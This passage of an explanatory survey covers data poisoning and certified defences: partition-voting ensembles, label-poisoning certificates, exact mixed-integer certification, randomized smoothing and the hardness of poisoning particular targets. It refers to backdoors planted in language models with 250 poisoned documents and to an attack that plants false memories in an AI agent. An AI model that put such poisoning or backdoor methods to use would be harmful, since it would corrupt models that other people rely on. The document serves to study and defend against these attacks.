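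For an attacker who wants errors throughout the stream, the result depends on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues proved this with two artificial tasks. The attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and, for the proofs, can add them anywhere in the stream. The learner accepts any input of length at most 1.

In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, because each clean example is enough to learn the rule.

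The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. The attacker can almost always cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. A rough calculation shows why. With a step size of 1, a clean example moves the weight on one feature by at most 1, and each feature appears about once in 10,000 clean examples. A poisoned example can include every feature at a value of 0.01, and so move all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01. For every 10,000 clean examples, the attacker adds 1,000 poisoned ones, which together can move every weight by up to 10.

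Experiments with the weak attacker gave similar results. With 10% of the examples poisoned at random positions, error rates were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews. When the filter was weak, poisoning caused more additional mistakes on film reviews than there were poisoned examples. Filters that kept 70% or 90% of the examples usually worked best, because stricter ones removed so much clean data that the model learned too slowly.

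The two attackers differ in their goals as well as their knowledge, so the comparison can't show how much seeing the future helps an attacker. But it does show that an attacker who knows only the past and can't choose when to attack is still dangerous when the task is hard.

### Guarantees and risk estimates

A worst-case guarantee and a risk estimate require different assumptions about what the attacker knows. A guarantee also holds against attackers who know less than it assumes. It should therefore assume that the attacker knows everything that could leak while the system is in use, except secrets that the defender can protect and replace as it would a key. Raff and colleagues' preprint describes one such leak, in which a badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's training data and code to anyone.

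A risk estimate predicts how much harm to expect, so it depends on how often each kind of attacker turns up:

expected success rate = sum over attackers k of P(k) · P(success | k)

Suppose 1% of the attackers facing the Android malware detector know everything and the other 99% know a fifth of its features. StingRay's success rate is 50% for the first group and 3% for the second, so the expected rate across all attackers is about 3.5%. Using the 50% figure for everyone would overstate the risk by a factor of about 14.

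But if the detector's details leak, all attackers could become better informed at once and succeed 50% of the time. With a 10% chance of such a leak, the expected success rate rises to 0.9 × 3.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 8%. The detector's owner can use that figure to decide whether to fix this problem before others, but not to promise customers that the detector will stop 92% of attacks, because after a leak it might stop only half.

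## What a robustness guarantee promises under its attack model

Hammoudeh (2023) distinguishes certified defences, which come with a proof that covers their whole attack model, from empirical defences, which attackers can often get around with little effort. But even a correct proof can guarantee less than readers might infer from its headline number. The guarantee depends on what counts as one change, which changes the attacker can make and how the defender trains the model.

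### Partition voting

Partition voting limits how many models a single poisoned example can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set it up like this:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example, and use it to divide the data into k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label that gets the most votes.

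An attacker who adds or deletes one example changes one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models look at a photograph, and 620 vote "dog" while 380 vote "cat". In the worst case, each added example turns one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap of 240 by two. After 120 additions the vote stands at 500 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the prediction survives 120 additions if that class is "dog" and 119 if it is "cat". In general it survives

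⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or deletions, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, usually in different parts. The same vote therefore withstands only about 60 replacements, so the ensemble tolerates half as many malicious examples from someone who swaps pictures on an expired domain as from someone who posts comments.

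The proof assumes nothing about what the poisoned examples look like, so they can be extreme outliers or look exactly like clean data. The attacker can also know the dataset, the hash and every model. The guarantee applies to individual predictions, whereas the sanitization bounds from 2017 covered only average error. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool an ensemble trained without poisoned data.

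Other versions of the method count the attacker's changes in different units. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to networks of linked records, where it works if each link or label affects only one part. Hammoudeh divides the features instead of the examples, so the budget is a number of features, and the guarantee covers changes to them in both training and test data.

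### Compared with 250 poisoned documents

Both 120 additions and 60 replacements are well below the 250 documents used to plant backdoors in language models. To guarantee a prediction against 250 additions, the winning label needs a lead of about 500 votes, such as 750 to 250. An ensemble of fewer than 500 models can't reach that lead even if the vote is unanimous.

This doesn't mean that 250 documents would defeat 1,000 models, since there would be only one poisoned document for every four models, and the attack on a single model failed with 100. If each model in the ensemble also needed more than 100, changing a majority of the votes would take over 50,000. Nobody has tested this, and the certificate doesn't include any such margin because it assumes that one document is enough to change a model's vote.

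Wang and Feizi found a margin of this kind with images. They trained classifiers on 1.28 million small photographs and planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned ones. The backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single network but 23% on an ensemble of 16, even though the guarantee for 16 models can never cover more than eight changes. With 384 poisoned photographs, it worked 97% of the time on the ensemble.

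Partition voting is also a poor fit for language models. The largest dataset in the 250-document experiments had 260 billion tokens. Splitting it among 1,000 models would leave each with 260 million, about 4% of the smallest dataset in those experiments. Free text is also hard to count as votes, because honest models may word the same answer differently. *SMSR* (2026) shows this with an attacker who plants false memories in an AI agent. When the defence counted identical strings, the attack succeeded in 93% of a small set of runs, because the honest answers split the vote. Counting each answer's verdict instead cut this to 13%, although the figure rose to 38% over a larger set.

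### What the votes cost in accuracy

Using more models allows larger certificates but leaves each model less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for attackers who can add or delete any examples. The last column shows how many changes they could allow and still certify correct predictions for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
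|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A model can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 20 or 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data among 250 models leaves each with about 200 photographs, and the average model classifies only 35% of test images correctly. The votes then spread across more classes, and the certificates shrink along with the accuracy. The loss of accuracy was even greater on Wang and Feizi's photographs, which come from 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.5% correctly, an ensemble of three 35.9%, and an ensemble of 16 only 18.3%. They used smaller networks for the ensembles and trained all 16 in less time than the single one, so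 computing time wasn't the obstacle.

Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare examples, because the vote limits the influence of any small group of training examples, whether or not they are poisoned. If no 120 added examples can change a prediction, then 120 clean ones can't either. Suppose a dataset contains 20 photographs of an unusual breed of dog. At most 20 of the 1,000 models are trained on any of them, so the other 980 or more have to recognise the breed from their training on other dogs. A single model trained on the whole dataset could learn from all 20.

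*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a trade-off like this is unavoidable. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partition voting would then be close to the best defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as any method can. A learner that needs 1,000 photographs could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones in a dataset of 50,000, and 100 in a dataset twice that size. Tolerance that grows with the dataset is an advantage over ordinary training, where the same 250 documents worked on datasets of very different sizes.

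### If the attacker can change only labels

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's guarantee rises from nine changes to 392, and accuracy from 70% to 89%, if the attacker can only change labels. The defender can then trust the images, so every model can learn what photographs look like from the whole dataset and needs labels only from its own part. A changed label also counts as one change instead of two, because the defender can assign images to parts without looking at labels.

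Even this guarantee assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label changes each model can withstand. Suppose three models all vote "dog", and changing their votes to "cat" takes 4, 7 and 9 label changes. The attacker needs two of the three votes, which takes at least 4 + 7 = 11 changes, so the prediction survives up to 10, whereas the original formula would guarantee only one.

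With this method, an ensemble of 10 models on CIFAR-10 withstood 219 label changes for the median image, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000 models of the same type. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better than an ensemble of the same type. Splitting the data may therefore be a poor choice when the individual models are already robust. However, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models of a different type withstood 392 changes, so the new method doesn't beat the older result on this measure. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks and approximate for real ones, though the approximation improves with width.

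### Exact certificates for ordinary training

Most developers train one model on all their data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents certificates for this case. After every training step, the method computes a range that always contains each parameter's true value, whatever the attacker does, but these ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

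Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this looseness by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Some of its variables must be whole numbers. Each training example i, for instance, has a variable sᵢ that equals 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's budget is the constraint

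s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n

A solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage. If it finishes, it has proved that no possible attack does more damage than the one it found. If it runs out of time, it returns the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage. The maximum possible damage lies between the damage from that attack and the upper limit.

The guarantee covers two attack models. In the bounded model, the attacker can change up to n examples, moving each feature by at most ε and each label by a set amount. In the arbitrary-replacement model, the attacker can replace up to n examples with any points within a fixed range, which can be wide enough to include every valid input. The attacker cannot change the size of the dataset in either model.

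Both also assume that the order of the training examples stays fixed, so a poisoned example takes the same place in the same batch as the clean one it replaces. The model's random starting values are fixed too. The certificate therefore applies to one random seed, and a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate. This is acceptable for a developer who records and reuses the seed, but the certificate provides little information about the training method in general.

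The exact method was tested on tiny problems, all using linear models with between 80 and 320 training examples and at most 10 features. On a set of 100 artificial points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. Still, the range-tracking methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting compared, so the exact method could prove guarantees on these problems that the older methods couldn't. It may be most useful for checking how much precision the faster methods lose.

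#### Why exact answers are hard

A faster solver will probably not remove this limit entirely. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels and wants one test input to get a particular label. The attacker knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not how. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the test input the attacker's label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no fast method works for every dataset unless P = NP.

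Gupta and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. The vertex cover problem is to pick the fewest points in a network so that every line between two points touches at least one picked point. Gupta and colleagues create a negative training example for each point and a positive one for each line. They choose the features so that an attacker who wants the test input mislabelled without changing a line's label must relabel at least one of the two points at that line's ends. The attack that changes the fewest labels therefore gives the smallest set of points that touches every line.

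Mohgaonkar and colleagues can nevertheless calculate exact certificates quickly for some two-class problems, because they fix the training method. With strong enough regularization, their model's prediction is a weighted vote of the training labels, and the best attack flips the most influential labels first. How hard it is to calculate robustness therefore depends on the assumptions about training as well as those about the attacker.

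For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit instead. In one case, relabelling two training images of a handwritten 0 was enough for some linear classifier to read a third 0 as a 4. But the limits are often far apart. For the US census data, the lower limit averaged 87 labels and the upper limit 2,542, out of about 80,000. An upper limit shows only that a classifier that makes the error exists, not that the victim would train it. When Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on the relabelled digits, the attack worked 17% of the time.

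### Certifying a norm ball

For changes at test time, randomized smoothing can certify large neural networks. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If the attacker changes the input slightly, the noisy copies of the altered input look much like noisy copies of the original, so the most common label can't change by much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed exactly how far this protection goes. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the top label has a probability p above one half, then no change with an l₂ size below

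R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value of the 224 × 224 cat photograph from the section on test-time changes by 0.64, where values run from 0 to 1, or change all 150,528 values by about 0.4 of a step on the original scale of 0 to 255. The certificate doesn't cover the brightened picture or the one with the sticker, which are at l₂ distances of 12 and 17, though the model may still handle them correctly.

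The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. The same is true of some certificates against poisoning, such as those in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks* (2025).

Smoothing can also protect training labels. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes an ensemble of classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels, where a larger margin between the top two predictions again gives a larger certificate. Smoothing works much less well for training images. Levine and Feizi cite a method whose largest certificate, for 13,007 images of ones and sevens, was a total l₂ distance of 2 across all the images.

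### When an average hides the hard targets

Most claims about attacks and defences come from experiments, which usually report an average. An attack that always works on half its targets and never on the rest has the same average success rate as one that works half the time on every target.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images and tried to make the model give one chosen photograph a chosen wrong label. They targeted 100 photographs of planes, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and ran every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every run, while 17% worked in less than 40% of runs.

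To predict which targets are hard to poison, researchers trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and checked every model's answer for a photograph after each of 40 passes through the data. The photograph's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is the share of these answers that were correct. The researchers then attacked the 50 photographs in each class with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA photographs and 94% on the low-EPA ones. A model's confidence at the end of training is no substitute for EPA, since in one comparison the photographs that were easier to poison had slightly higher final confidence.

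A test with a large attacker budget can also hide these differences by making every target look equally vulnerable. For dogs, the success rates were 96% and 99% when the attacker could alter 1% of the images, but 26% and 66% when the attacker could alter only 0.1%.

EPA is better at finding extremes than at ranking ordinary photographs. Across 200 random planes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for another attack. Some low-EPA photographs are easy targets because clean models already misclassify them. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA photographs and 25% of the time on low-EPA ones, the opposite of what EPA predicts. Xu and colleagues think the models had too little training data.

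The recommendation to test attacks on the hardest targets is right for a claim that an attack works on anyone. A defence claimed to protect everyone needs to be tested on the easiest targets, by attackers who take the defence into account. The average result across targets is still useful for estimating total harm if attackers choose their targets at random, but they may well not.

### What a claim has to state

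In their abstract, Levine and Feizi report certificates for at least half of the MNIST test images "against over 500 poison image insertions". A reader needs seven facts to check a claim like this, and the table gives them from the rest of the paper.

| A claim has to state | Levine and Feizi's claim about MNIST |
|---|---|
| Goal | Change the ensemble's label for one test image; the attacker gets a fresh budget for each image |
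| Access | Add examples to the training set and delete them from it |
| Budget and its unit | 509 additions and deletions in total, with 60,000 clean examples; a replacement counts as two |
| Allowed points | Any image with any label |
| Knowledge | Unlimited |
| Training procedure | 3,000 networks with about 20 images each, fixed seeds, examples in sorted order, majority vote |
| Metric | The share of test images that the ensemble labels correctly and can certify; this is 50% at 509 changes, and accuracy without an attack is 93.4% |

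The budget of 509 covers only 254 replaced images. The claim is stronger than it may seem because it allows a fresh budget for each test image, while a real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples, and a set that changes one prediction may not change the others. But up to half of the test images have a smaller certificate or none, and the certified budget depends heavily on the dataset, since the same method certifies only nine changes on CIFAR-10.

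With these details, anyone can try to refute the claim. They would need to find an image that the ensemble certifies against 509 changes, and a set of at most 509 additions to and deletions from the training data that changes the label the ensemble gives that image. To test a candidate set, they would retrain only the networks whose parts of the training data it changes.
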